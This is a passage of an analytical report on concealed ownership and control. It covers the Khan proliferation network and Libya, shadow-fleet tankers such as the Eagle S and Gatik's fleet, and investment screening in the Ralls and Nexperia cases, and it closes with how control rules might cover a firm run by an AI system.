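- In March 2003 Libyan envoys told British intelligence that they wanted to "clear the air" about banned weapons, but for months they resisted inspections.
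- On 25 September the CIA's director, George Tenet, showed Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, blueprints that should have been in a vault in Islamabad.
- On 3 October (4 October in the Malaysian account) the *BBC China* reached the Italian port of Taranto. Officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts that the ship's papers described as used machine parts.
- On 7 October a British officer confronted the Libyans with the seizure, and they agreed to let American and British experts in.
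- On 19 December Libya publicly renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons.

Khan confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004, received a conditional pardon and was placed under house arrest. He insisted he had acted without the government's knowledge, which many experts doubted.

### Tracing people or looking at equipment

Almost every step leading to the seizure came from tracing people and companies, and nobody singled out the *BBC China* because its cargo looked odd. After the seizure, Malaysian police showed photographs of the parts to the country's nuclear experts, who said the pieces could fit many industrial or household devices and that they would need to see much more of the assembly to identify it. Centrifuge specialists who had the parts in hand would probably have done better.

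*Case Study*, the Libya chapter of a US presidential commission's 2005 report on intelligence, reaches a similar conclusion from classified records. It finds that penetrating Khan's network was critical to understanding Libya's nuclear programme, and that technical methods such as satellite imagery contributed little.

Equipment mattered more once the ship was in port. Libya could not explain the parts away, and the commission considered them a critical factor in Libya's decision to open its programme. Inspection also corrected a mistake that came from tracing purchases. American agencies had estimated that Libya could have enough material for a warhead as early as 2007, but the commission found that analysts had equated buying parts with being able to use them. Inspectors learned that Libya had never received the rotating parts of the advanced centrifuges, without which the other parts were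 useless, and had not put uranium through any machine. A South African company in the network had tried to make those rotating parts and failed.

An Iranian exile group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, when construction was well under way. The IAEA's investigation of the plant's equipment then led back to Pakistan, independently of the *BBC China*. In Libya, by contrast, intelligence had identified the supplier when the country was only testing its first few centrifuges. Albright and Hinderstein thought that if nobody had exposed the network, Libya could have assembled its plant in another four or five years, by 2007 or 2008. On that estimate, the evidence of April 2000 gave about seven years' warning.

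The Americans and their allies still didn't know everything about the network. They missed many centrifuge parts from Turkey that were also aboard the *BBC China*. Those parts went on to Libya, which later handed them over. Tahir told the police that he sent another consignment of electrical equipment through Dubai two weeks after the seizure, and that it also arrived without trouble.

### Whether governments waited too long

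Britain and the United States let the network operate for more than three years after they understood what it was. British officials held back so that the agencies could learn how far it extended and what else Khan had sold. In his memoir, which Tobey quotes at length, Tenet defends the delay by arguing that if the agencies had acted on the first piece of evidence, they would have removed only the top of the network and it would have grown back. He says the CIA watched Khan closely in the meantime.

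The outcome gives this argument some support. The authorities made arrests on three continents, and their evidence helped persuade both Libya and Musharraf to act. If they had made a single early seizure instead, they might have lost their sources and left the other workshops running.

Albright and Hinderstein consider the affair a failure, because Khan bought and sold for more than two decades while governments put other priorities first. They doubt that Iran could have learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges without the network, which supplied it with 500 older machines in the mid-1990s. The Los Angeles Times article accuses the CIA of delay and also alleges that American officials pressed Switzerland to halt its inquiry into the Tinners and destroy the evidence, partly to hide how many nuclear secrets had reached the market. The officials said they were protecting intelligence operations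 and keeping the information from terrorists.

The critics have a stronger case about the years before 2000. Iran made most of its purchases in that period, when governments had many hints about Khan and did little with them. The later wait had a purpose and did less to spread hardware, since Libya gave up what it had bought. But it also gave the network three more years to copy its designs. The IAEA found that much of the sensitive information, including material on weapon design, existed in electronic form, so no government can be sure that it has recovered every copy.

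### Resolution 1540 and controls on end use

The Malaysian police concluded that SCOPE had broken no law, and they were probably right. Malaysian law did not cover the parts, and Malaysia did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on lists of nuclear-related goods that need an export licence. Workshops in South Africa and Turkey also supplied the network, even though both countries were members, and other members sold them goods with almost no checks on the final use.

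On 28 April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every member state to outlaw attempts by non-state groups to make, acquire or supply weapons of mass destruction. States must also control exports of related goods, their passage through ports such as Dubai, and the financing of such trade. The resolution explicitly calls for controls on end users. But each state writes and enforces its own laws, and Albright and Hinderstein expected the results to be uneven. The United Arab Emirates passed an export control law in 2007. Malaysia, where police had found nothing to charge SCOPE with in 2004, passed one in 2010.

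The Nuclear Suppliers Group changed its rules in May 2004, when its members agreed to adopt "catch-all" controls, which the United States and many others already had. These controls depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. For example, a British workshop can normally export aluminium rings without a licence if they appear on no control list. Under Britain's catch-all rule, it needs a licence if the government has warned it that the rings may be for a nuclear weapons programme, or if it knows or suspects this itself.

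A rule of this kind would probably not have stopped SCOPE on its own, because the managers said they believed the oil and gas story. But it would have given Malaysian officials a legal way to hold the shipments once somebody told them about Libya. British and American intelligence officers first approached the Malaysian police on 10 November 2003, five weeks after the seizure and 20 months after British analysts knew of the Malaysian production.

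The Proliferation Security Initiative, a 2003 American-led agreement to cooperate in stopping suspicious cargoes, also gained support from the affair. Condoleezza Rice credited it with the seizure of the *BBC China*, but Tenet wrote that the initiative had almost nothing to do with the seizure. Tobey thinks the ship would almost certainly have been stopped without the initiative, but that it made German and Italian help easier to get.

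### Front companies since Khan

Two American prosecutions suggest the method still works well enough for buyers to keep using it, though both rest on allegations and involve only networks the authorities found. In January 2024 the Justice Department announced charges against four people in China, accusing them of using front companies there to send American electronics to Iranian military suppliers from 2007 until at least 2020. If that is right, the scheme lasted at least 13 years, most of them under strict sanctions and end-use rules.

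In the other case, the department charged five men in January 2020 with buying American goods for Pakistan's nuclear and missile programmes through Business World, a front company in Rawalpindi, and other firms. The indictment lists 38 exports between 2014 and 2019 from 35 American companies, barely more than one each. Prosecutors did not accuse any of the 35 of complicity. A sales manager checking for past orders from the same customer would usually have found none, and only someone who could see the sales of all 35 companies could have noticed that the goods were going to the same place.

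## Oil tankers with unknown owners

Oil tankers are much harder to hide than boxes of centrifuge parts. Every large merchant ship has a seven-digit number under a scheme run by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. The number stays the same until the ship is scrapped, even if its name, flag and owner change. Tankers broadcast their positions by radio, and satellites can photograph a ship that has switched off its transmitter. Analysts can work out how much oil a tanker can carry from its recorded size, but they often can't find out who owns the ship.

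The problem is worst in the *shadow fleet*, the mostly old tankers that carry oil from sanctioned countries, including Russia, Iran and Venezuela. The fleet grew quickly after December 2022, when the G7 and the European Union capped the price of Russian crude at $60 a barrel. Western companies could ship or insure the oil only if it sold at or below the cap, so sellers who wanted a higher price needed tankers with no Western owner or insurer.

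### Who decides where a tanker sails

A tanker usually has several companies behind it. The table shows their roles for one tanker, the *Eagle S*, which Finnish forces boarded in December 2024 after it damaged undersea cables. The names come from *Judgment of the District Court of Helsinki in the Eagle S case* (2025).

| Role | What it involves | On the *Eagle S* |
|---|---|---|
| Registered owner | Holds legal title to the ship | Caravella LLC-FZ |
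| Beneficial owner | Ultimately owns or controls the registered owner | Not named |
| Technical manager | Looks after safety, repairs and usually the crew | Not named; Peninsular Maritime India employed the officers |
| Commercial manager | Finds cargoes and negotiates contracts | Not named |
| Charterer | Hires the ship to carry oil | Not named |
| Flag state | Registers the ship and has the main legal authority over it at sea | Cook Islands |
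| Insurer | Pays for spills and collisions | Not named |

On a time charter, the charterer chooses the ports, much as Williams chose when AES's power plants ran. For a single voyage, the charterer agrees on the ports with the commercial manager, who acts for the beneficial owner. The captain can refuse an unsafe order but doesn't choose the destination. The registered owner is the easiest party to identify but often makes no decisions about the voyage. Charter contracts are private, so an analyst can track a tanker as it loads in Russia and unloads in India without knowing who ordered the voyage.

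Honest shipowners use similar structures. They commonly put each ship in its own company, so that someone with a claim against one ship can't easily reach the others. The American research group C4ADS (2026) notes that Greek owners often form these companies in Liberia and the Marshall Islands.

### How many ships, and how many unknown owners

*What Is Left of the Shadow Fleet to Sanction?* (KSE Institute, Kyiv School of Economics, 2026) counts 862 tankers that have carried Russian oil under the price cap and have no links to the G7 and its allies. Of these, 695 were still carrying it in the year to May 2026. *Maritime shadow fleet* (S&P Global, 2025) counts 940 tankers, or 17 per cent of the world's oil tankers above a minimum size. The shipbroker BRS put the fleet at 1,140 in August 2025 (cited in Atlantic Council, *The shadow fleet is undermining the maritime order more brazenly than ever*).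 The ship-tracking platform MarineTraffic counted 2,793 vessels in April 2026 (cited in Avcioglu, 2026, *Shadow fleet contracts in April, but oil flows remain high*).

These numbers differ so much because there is no official definition. KSE counts only ships that carry Russian oil, while S&P Global also counts those that carry Iranian or Venezuelan oil. MarineTraffic looks for risk markers such as an unknown manager or a lack of mainstream insurance.

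If a tanker with a well-known Greek owner carried Russian crude at a legal price, KSE would not count it as part of the fleet. S&P Global would put it in a separate, lower-risk group of 2,217 tankers, which would more than triple the total if added to the 940. Analysts therefore agree fairly well on which ships exist but not on which belong to the fleet. Whether a ship belongs depends partly on who owns and insures it.

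The share with unknown owners is harder to establish. In S&P Global's 2025 count, 420 of the 940 tankers, or 45 per cent, had opaque ownership or past Russian, Iranian or Venezuelan connections. Some of those 420 may have known owners. The other 520 were sanctioned or linked to sanctioned companies, and some of them may also have unknown owners.

S&P Global's *Russian Shadow Shipping* (2023) examined 880 ships that had called at Russian ports since the price cap and were connected to companies founded in 2022. It found no ultimate owner listed for 511 of them, or 58 per cent. Because the companies were new, the arrangements behind these ships had also changed recently.

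Analysts can sometimes group ships without identifying the owner. *45 Shadow Fleet Tankers Trace to One Hong Kong Nominee* (Romi, 2026) links 45 tankers, each owned by a separate single-ship company, to one untraceable name. Most of the ships' managers had addresses in the same city in Azerbaijan. Romi works for Windward, which sells this kind of analysis. A nominee can also serve several unrelated clients, so the 45 ships may have more than one real owner. Even so, if inspectors found forged insurance papers on one ship, they would know to check the other 44.

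### Gatik Ship Management

Gatik Ship Management, a Mumbai company, had two chemical tankers in 2021 and 58 ships worth $1.6 billion by April 2023, according to a *Financial Times* investigation reported by The Wire. Newsbase's *Mystery fleet transports at least 83mn barrels of Russian crude to India* includes Gatik among only 20 companies worldwide that owned 50 or more tankers, but it is unclear whether Gatik really owned its ships.

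Equasis, a public shipping database, listed Gatik as a manager of tankers, but according to Air Freight News, Gatik was not listed as their beneficial owner. One of the tankers, *Jumbo*, came under Gatik's management on 3 February 2023 and called at Ust-Luga, a Russian port on the Baltic, eight days later.

Gatik did not appear in India's corporate registry, Eastern Mirror (2023) reported, and had registered as an exporter only that March. It shared an address in a Mumbai shopping mall with Buena Vista Shipping, which had reported assets of a little over $100,000 two years earlier. Nobody could establish who owned Buena Vista. A company of that size could not have bought a fleet worth about 16,000 times its assets, so somebody else must have supplied the money.

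Publicity then made the ownership records worse. Lloyd's List reports that St Kitts and Nevis struck 36 Gatik tankers off its register (*St Kitts and Nevis deflags 36 tankers*) and that Gatik moved at least four ships to the register of landlocked Mongolia. In April and May 2023, Gatik's ships began passing to new companies, some outside India. By July, databases linked Gatik to just four tankers, although one ownership database still listed it as the suspected beneficial owner of about 60, according to TradeWinds. S&P Global had already concluded that Gatik was not the ultimate owner.

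In a statement that summer, Gatik called itself a ship manager and blamed the media for "the owner's decision to withdraw vessels", but did not name the owner. TradeWinds described Gatik as a favoured carrier for Rosneft, Russia's state-controlled oil company. Rosneft might therefore have directed the fleet as its main customer without owning any ships, but an independent owner could equally have chosen to work for the biggest exporter. The ships were still easy to track by their IMO numbers.

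### The *Eagle S*

On 25 December 2024, the *Eagle S* was sailing from Ust-Luga towards the Mediterranean when worn securing gear failed and its anchor fell to the seabed. The ship dragged the anchor for about 90 kilometres. At 12.26 pm it damaged EstLink 2, a power cable between Finland and Estonia. When the Finnish authorities called at 3.20 pm, the ship's officers wrongly reported that both anchors were up. Between 6.04 and 6.44 pm the ship damaged four telecommunications cables.

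The authorities urged the *Eagle S* into Finnish territorial waters and boarded it there. They held it until March 2025, according to The Maritime Executive's *Helsinki Court Dismisses Charges in Case of Cable Damage* (2025).

The Helsinki District Court wanted to know who employed the three officers on trial. Caravella, the registered owner, and Peninsular, the crewing company, sent a joint reply. The court concluded from it that Peninsular was the employer, which answered the legal question, and the judgment does not trace ownership or control beyond the two companies. Peninsular asked the Finnish state for more than €831,000 and $537,000 for lawyers, accommodation, salaries and other costs, but the trial did not require anyone to find out who had supplied that money.

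The prosecutors argued that the officers had deliberately neglected their duties. They did not claim that the officers meant to cut the cables or were following someone's orders, so the court never had to consider whether Russia had directed the ship.

In October 2025 the court dismissed the charges because it had no jurisdiction. The damage had occurred in Finland's exclusive economic zone, outside its territorial waters. Under Article 97 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the flag state or an officer's home country can prosecute the officer over a collision or other "incident of navigation" in that zone. The court ordered the Finnish state to pay the officers' legal costs, about €193,000 in total.

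The Helsinki Court of Appeal overturned most of this decision on 27 August 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Has the Eagle Landed?* (2026). It accepted that the anchor had fallen by accident, but held that the event stopped being an accident when the crew gave false information and let the anchor drag for over three more hours, according to Dagens PS's *Rättegång efter kabelsabotage*. The Record's *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* reports that the court sent the case back for trial, but the three officers had already left Finland. They and the shipping company asked the Supreme Court for permission to appeal and were still waiting for an answer in late October, according to LB.ua's *операція проти судна Eagle S обійшлася Фінляндії майже в 14 млн євро* (2026).

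The owners of EstLink 2 are claiming about €105 million from the three officers, who presumably can't pay it. The obvious alternative was to seize the ship, but it has gone too. Selling it would probably have covered only part of the claim, since the average Gatik tanker was worth about $28 million.

### Acting against the ship instead of the owner

Governments have increasingly put individual ships on their sanctions lists. An EU listing bars a tanker from EU ports and bars EU companies from providing it with many services. The listing uses the ship's IMO number, so it still applies if the ship is sold or renamed. To list a tanker for carrying Russian oil, the European Commission wants evidence that the ship did so within the past year. Satellite images and port records can provide this evidence without identifying the owner. By June 2026, 583 of KSE's 862 tankers had been listed by at least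 one Western government. The EU and Britain had each listed about 550, while the United States had listed only 227.

Western diplomats also pressed flag states to remove the ships. Barbados and Palau struck all Russian tankers off their registers, and Panama has cut the number on its register by almost two-thirds since May 2025, according to Babel's *Росія перевела 107 суден тіньового флоту під свій прапор через тиск санкцій*. Some owners responded by claiming flags they had no right to fly. This was risky because any country's warships may board a ship with no nationality, whereas normally only the flag state can stop a ship on the high seas.

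Boardings and seizures then became more common. In February 2026 India's coast guard announced that it had seized three sanctioned tankers, and American forces were seizing ships as far away as the Indian Ocean, according to the Hindustan Times' *The U.S. is hunting the shadow fleet*. Authorities could board and seize ships without knowing who would lose money as a result.

Russia responded by giving the ships its own flag. Between January 2025 and June 2026, 107 vessels joined its register, 87 per cent of which were already under sanctions. Over roughly the last nine months of that period, the number of shadow-fleet ships with false flags fell from 101 to 45. Russia added only three ships in June, but *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace* (FleetLeaks, 2026) reported in October that another 86 had joined since the beginning of July. The Atlantic Council reports that Russian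 warships have also begun escorting tankers through the English Channel and the Baltic.

The seizures forced Russia to accept legal responsibility for ships it had previously avoided being linked to. This provided some of the information missing from ownership records. A Russian flag shows which government will object if someone boards the ship, though it still doesn't identify the owner.

### Did less oil move?

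Russia's seaborne exports of crude and refined products barely changed between 2022 and 2025, slipping from an average of 5.8 million barrels a day to 5.7 million, according to S&P Global. KSE Institute's monthly figures show no decline in 2026. The shares in its *Shadow fleet tracker MAR26* (2026) imply that the shadow fleet carried about 2.3 million barrels of Russian crude a day in February, and the same calculation from its *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker JUN26* (2026) gives about 2.8 million in May.

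Listing a ship can still reduce how much oil it delivers by making each trip slower, though Russia seems to have found enough ships to compensate. If 240 tankers each carry 700,000 barrels and a round trip takes 60 days, they deliver 2.8 million barrels a day. If buyers become nervous and the round trip takes 90 days, the same ships deliver under 1.9 million barrels a day, and the exporter needs 120 more tankers to make up the difference.

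There is better evidence that sanctions and seizures raised costs. In February 2026 about 300 million barrels of Russian and Iranian oil were at sea, and traders were struggling to find buyers. *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the price of Urals, Russia's main export crude, had fallen in December to its lowest since 2022. The crisis in the Strait of Hormuz then raised oil prices, and the United States temporarily eased access to Russian oil already on tankers, so the figures for spring 2026 don't show what sanctions would have achieved on their own.

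The United States largely shut off Venezuela's oil shipments to China and Cuba with what the Hindustan Times article calls a "quasi blockade". American forces have found it harder to stop Iranian ships, a significant number of which have evaded a blockade of Iran's ports.

### Warning without a name

Knowing the tanker's owner would have helped Finland little on the afternoon of 25 December. The ship's position and unexplained loss of speed were much better evidence of danger. The second cable broke more than five and a half hours after the first, and the authorities might have saved the other four cables if they had insisted on seeing the anchor at 3.20 pm. An earlier inspection could have given more warning, because the anchor's brake was worn and its securing cable had rusted.

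When the danger lies in what a particular ship is doing, authorities can therefore act against the ship without identifying its owner. This takes time and money and can provoke a confrontation. Finland needed 20 months to get a ruling that it could try the officers, and a country that boards a Russian-flagged tanker may now have to deal with a naval escort. It also leaves victims with nobody to sue. FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026) reports that when the tanker *Caroline Bezengi* ran aground off Oman, its registered owner had already dissolved and no insurer came forward.

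If someone had ordered the *Eagle S* to cut the cables, stopping the ship would not have kept that person from sending another. To prevent that, Finland would have needed to know who gave the order. Finland also had the advantage that ships leaving Russia's Baltic ports must pass close to its coast. A government worried about a factory in another country would not have that advantage.

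## Foreign investment screening: the Ralls wind farms and Nexperia

Finland started asking who was behind the *Eagle S* only after the ship's anchor had broken five cables. Governments that screen foreign investment usually examine who would control a power plant, a port or a chip factory before the buyer takes it over. If they have concerns, they can refuse the deal, attach conditions or, when the buyer has already paid, order the buyer to sell.

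The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury, screens foreign investments. The buyer and seller usually file a notice describing the deal. CFIUS can clear it outright or on conditions, for instance that only American citizens may run a plant's computer network. Only the president can block a deal permanently or undo a completed one.

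### The American definition of control

CFIUS can review any transaction with a foreign person that could lead to foreign control of an American business, as Sullivan & Cromwell's *Final CFIUS Regulations Are Effective Today* explains. Under eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, the power that counts as control may be "direct or indirect, whether or not exercised". An investor who could give orders therefore has control even if it acts through three holding companies or has never given any.

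The regulation then lists ways of holding this power. An investor may have a majority of the votes or a dominant minority, such as 30 per cent when nobody else has more than 2 per cent. It may also have seats on the board, other people's proxy votes, a special share with extra rights, a contract, or a formal or informal arrangement to act in concert with others. The list ends with "other means", so it also covers methods it doesn't name.

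The power must extend to important matters, and the regulation gives ten examples. Six are selling the main assets, merging or dissolving the business, closing or moving a plant, approving the budget, choosing new lines of business, and signing or ending significant contracts. The other four are setting the rules for confidential information, appointing senior managers, appointing staff with access to sensitive technology, and changing the company's constitution on any of these points.

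When several foreigners hold shares, CFIUS considers whether they are related, coordinate with each other or answer to the same government. Six ordinary protections for small shareholders do not amount to control by themselves. They include a veto on selling all of the company's assets and the right to buy enough new shares to avoid dilution. CFIUS judges other protections case by case.

The table shows how the regulation applies all this to its own examples.

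| Stake | Other rights | Control? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent, held by a partnership's general partner | Sole authority over important matters | Yes |
| 7 per cent | Can end the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| 9 per cent | Vetoes, including over the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13 per cent | One of seven board seats and the standard protections | No |
| 20 per cent | Has signed an irrevocable promise to stay passive | No |
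| 50 per cent, split equally among five foreigners | They financed the purchase jointly and vote as a block | Yes |
| 50 per cent, split in the same way | No arrangement between them | No |

A register with a 25 per cent threshold would get most of these cases wrong. It would miss the holders of 2, 7 and 9 per cent and treat the two groups of five investors identically. But the American test takes more work to apply, because CFIUS has to read the contracts and find out about unwritten understandings. The law firm Pillsbury notes that this approach deliberately avoids bright lines. As a result, companies are less certain whether they need to file.

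A foreign customer that sent the motor factory its production schedule every Monday might still fall outside the rules. The list of ten matters is open-ended but doesn't include daily production, and an ordinary supply contract isn't an acquisition. The rules do cover a long lease under which the tenant makes substantially all the business decisions as if it were the owner.

### The Ralls wind farms

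In March 2012 Ralls Corporation bought four companies that held the land rights and permits for wind farms in northern Oregon. Ralls was an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, both executives of the Sany Group, a Chinese machinery maker. They planned to install Sany turbines. The sites were in or near restricted airspace that the US Navy used for training, including bombing practice.

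Ralls was incorporated in the United States, but a company formed there still counts as a foreign person if foreigners control it. Ralls notified CFIUS in June, about three months after completing the purchase. CFIUS told it to stop building, and on 28 September President Obama ordered it to sell the wind-farm companies and clear its equipment from the sites, the first such presidential order since 1990.

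Obama's order did not explain what the danger was, so the public could not check whether the government's suspicion was justified. Ralls argued that many other turbines, some of them foreign-owned, already stood in and around the same airspace. If so, the government cared about who would control these turbines, and an analyst who counted turbines or megawatts would have noticed nothing unusual.

Ralls sued. Federal law bars courts from reviewing the president's findings in these cases, but Ralls could still challenge the procedure. The US District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed that challenge in 2013 in *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States*, ruling that Ralls had lost no protected property interest and had received a sufficient hearing anyway.

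On appeal, the D.C. Circuit disagreed on 15 July 2014 in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S* (2014). No federal court had previously considered how the constitutional right to due process applies to CFIUS, according to *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS* (Wakeman, 2014). Eversheds Sutherland writes that the government owed Ralls notice of the decision, the unclassified information behind it and a chance to rebut that information. The government could still withhold classified evidence, according to Morgan Lewis, so a company might never learn the main reason for a decision.

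The ruling most helps buyers that notify CFIUS after completing a purchase. Debevoise's *CFIUS Review Requires Due Process* (2014) points out that most buyers notify it earlier, when their rights to the property are still conditional. Ralls had a strong claim partly because it had already completed its purchase when it notified CFIUS. It settled with the government in 2015 and agreed to sell, so no court tested the evidence.

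### Deals that nobody reported

Ralls reported its own deal to CFIUS, but the committee's staff also search news reports, commercial databases and tips for deals that nobody has reported. They put forward 396 such deals for consideration from 2020 to 2023 and requested filings for 49, or about 12 per cent, according to the committee's annual reports to Congress.

These figures do not give a success rate, because nobody knows how many deals the staff missed. CFIUS found half of the deals it would have wanted to examine if there were 98 in those years, but only a tenth if there were 490. The staff also search for transactions, which tend to leave some trace in the press or in company filings, while a change in who gives the orders at a plant may leave none.

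Britain gives buyers a stronger reason to report, because a purchase that requires approval is void without it. Under the National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, a buyer must get approval before its stake in a company in any of 17 sensitive sectors passes 25, 50 or 75 per cent. In the year to March 2024 the government received 906 notifications, of which 33 were requests to validate deals already completed. Those requests came from buyers who chose to report, so they give little indication of how many deals went unreported.

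British ministers can also call in deals outside the compulsory categories, generally for up to five years afterwards, if the buyer gains "material influence" over a company with a stake of less than 25 per cent. Unlike the American rules, the Act applies to domestic buyers. It covers assets as well as companies, and a person who gains the right to direct how an asset is used can count as gaining control of it. This test comes closer to covering *de facto direction* than most ownership law does.

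The European Union leaves the decision to its member states. Its current regulation, from 2019, has them share information but does not require them to screen investments. It also left a gap for layered ownership. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Hungary, which had blocked a Hungarian company from buying a gravel quarry because the buyer's ownership chain ran through Bermuda. The court held that the regulation did not cover a purchase by a company based in the EU.

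Negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed in December 2025 to revise the EU's investment screening rules. The revision would make every member state screen foreign investments in a common list of sensitive sectors, including semiconductors and AI. It would also cover investments by EU companies that foreign investors control. The new rules will apply 18 months after they enter into force, in mid-2027 at the earliest.

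### Nexperia's order and the Amsterdam court

In November 2022, Britain used its National Security and Investment Act to make the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia sell at least 86 per cent of a chip plant in Newport, Wales. Nexperia's owner, the Chinese technology company Wingtech, had completed its takeover by 2019. The Netherlands had no general screening law until 2023, so Dutch officials never vetted the purchase under one.

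Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips in huge numbers for cars and electronics. Its factories in Germany and Britain produce most of its silicon wafers, and plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut, package and test them. Before the dispute, about 70 per cent of its shipments came from one plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). The wafer factories and the packaging plants depend on each other to produce usable chips.

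The trouble in 2025 concerned Zhang Xuezheng, who controlled Wingtech and was Nexperia's chief executive. American officials had already put Wingtech on a trade blacklist, and in June they warned the Dutch that Nexperia might lose access to the American market if Zhang stayed, according to DutchNews.nl's *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). The minister of economic affairs, Vincent Karremans, later told parliament that Zhang had been moving equipment, money and know-how to a foreign company he controlled outside the Nexperia group. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025) adds that there were plans to close or greatly shrink the European sites once enough had been moved. Zhang's lawyers described him as a successful businessman steering the company through a difficult geopolitical period.

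On 30 September 2025 Karremans invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. His order barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities and staff for a year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). He could also block or reverse decisions that might harm the company (Government of the Netherlands, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). Karremans insisted that he was only a supervisor and had not taken control. He probably had under the American definition, which counts a veto over important matters as control even if the holder never uses it.

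A separate case began the next day, when several of Nexperia's directors went to the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that deals with company disputes. The court suspended Zhang, appointed a director with a casting vote and put all but one of the shares in the hands of an administrator. The court's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* explains that the shares still belong to Yuching Holding, a Wingtech subsidiary. Yuching has lost its majority of the votes but kept one share so that it could attend meetings and see shareholder information.

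Wingtech had owned Nexperia openly for six years, so an ownership check in September 2025 would have found nothing new. The minister was alarmed by how the chief executive was using his position, which the directors who went to court had seen from inside the company.

### Who ran the plant in Dongguan

China responded on 4 October 2025 by requiring export licences for chips from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Within weeks, car makers were running short of parts. Jacobs reports in *Dutch government hands chipmaker Nexperia back to Chinese owner after political standoff* that Honda halted production of some cars and Nissan cut output at two factories. Nexperia had the same physical capacity as in September, but much of it could no longer supply the customers who needed it.

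Beijing eased the restrictions after Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of October, and the Dutch suspended their order on 19 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) presents the suspension as a response to Chinese goodwill. The court's measures remained in force, so Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia, although several headlines said it had. Dow Jones corrected its story, *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner* (Calatayud and Kirby, 2025).

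By then head office was no longer in charge of its Chinese plants. It complained that the Chinese unit was ignoring its instructions, while the Chinese unit complained that head office had stopped sending wafers (The Independent, *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*). In an open letter on 27 November, head office said that its repeated attempts to restore contact had got no response (Vimal, 2025, *Nexperia calls on Chinese units to help rebuild disrupted supply chain*). Eleven months later it still could not get financial information about subsidiaries it legally owned (Evertiq, 2026, *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response*).

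The table shows how ownership, votes and day-to-day direction have come apart.

| | Nexperia in the Netherlands | Its Chinese subsidiaries |
|---|---|---|
| Legal owner | Yuching Holding, part of Wingtech | Nexperia, although a Chinese court has frozen some of the shares |
| Who holds the votes | An administrator chosen by the Amsterdam court, except for one share | Nexperia, on paper |
| Who gives the orders | Interim managers in Nijmegen | Local managers, whom the Dutch officials consider to be under Wingtech's control |

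Wingtech is at the top of both ownership chains, but it can't run the Dutch company it owns, and the Dutch company can't run the Chinese ones. A complete and truthful share register would have shown the ownership but not these limits on control.

Each side is now building the half of the business it lost. The Chinese side began looking for other wafer suppliers in late 2025 and has restarted the Dongguan plant. Head office is expanding in Malaysia and the Philippines and hiring outside manufacturers. Li (2026) raises the prospect of two increasingly separate supply chains in *One Nexperia, two supply chains?* Much of the new capacity replaces plants that each side can no longer use, so someone who measured only capacity might mistake it for healthy growth.

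Nexperia eventually recorded the split in its accounts, removing five Chinese subsidiaries with effect from 1 October 2025 because it had lost actual control of them. IFRS 10 would require much the same treatment. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports one-off losses of $1.18 billion. The results appeared around the end of November 2026, 14 months after the date they give for the loss of control. Revenue for 2025 had fallen by only 1 per cent, to $2.04 billion, so nobody could have told from sales alone that car factories had stopped.

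The courts have since issued conflicting orders. Wingtech sued Nexperia and some of its managers in China for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion), and Nexperia is suing in Amsterdam for $2 billion from Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese subsidiaries, according to EFE's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia y revela demanda* (2026). On 2 November 2026 a Dongguan court barred several Nexperia companies and managers from selling shares, assets or intellectual property, with fines of 100,000 yuan a day for violations.

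Nine days later the Amsterdam court forbade Wingtech to use the Dongguan ruling to stop such sales. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that most of the obligations carry fines of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total. A Nexperia executive who sold a patent might therefore act lawfully in Amsterdam but owe a fine in Dongguan. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the Dutch ruling has no legal effect in China, according to the Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*.

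The court-appointed officials may now look for new investors. Wingtech says they proposed a "Two Circles" structure that would leave it the Chinese companies and give outsiders control of everything else. Wingtech rejected the idea as expropriation. The officials deny seeking to divide the company, but say that Wingtech and the local managers have in effect already separated the Chinese part.

### What would have to change to cover an AI-run firm

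Suppose an American citizen owns the motor factory and gives an AI system authority over its budget, its contracts and the choice of managers. The system decides at least three of the ten matters in the American definition of control. CFIUS still has nothing to review, because no foreign person is involved and nobody has bought anything.

The definition itself needs little change. It already covers "other means", and the phrase "whether or not exercised" would cover someone who could change an AI model's instructions at 200 factories but had not yet done so.

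The larger problem is what triggers a report. Congress would have to require one whenever authority over the listed matters passes to someone or something new, even without a sale. American rules already do this partly, because a change in a foreign investor's rights can count as a transaction even if the investor buys no more shares. Congress would also have to cover domestic firms, as Britain's Act does.

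Even the British Act applies only when a person gains control, and an AI system is not a legal person. Ministers could arguably call in an agreement that gave a software supplier the right to direct a factory. They would find this harder if the owner downloaded a free model and let it run the plant, since no other person would have acquired anything. Under a new rule, officials would therefore need to establish who can overrule the system, who can change its instructions and whether anyone can switch it off.

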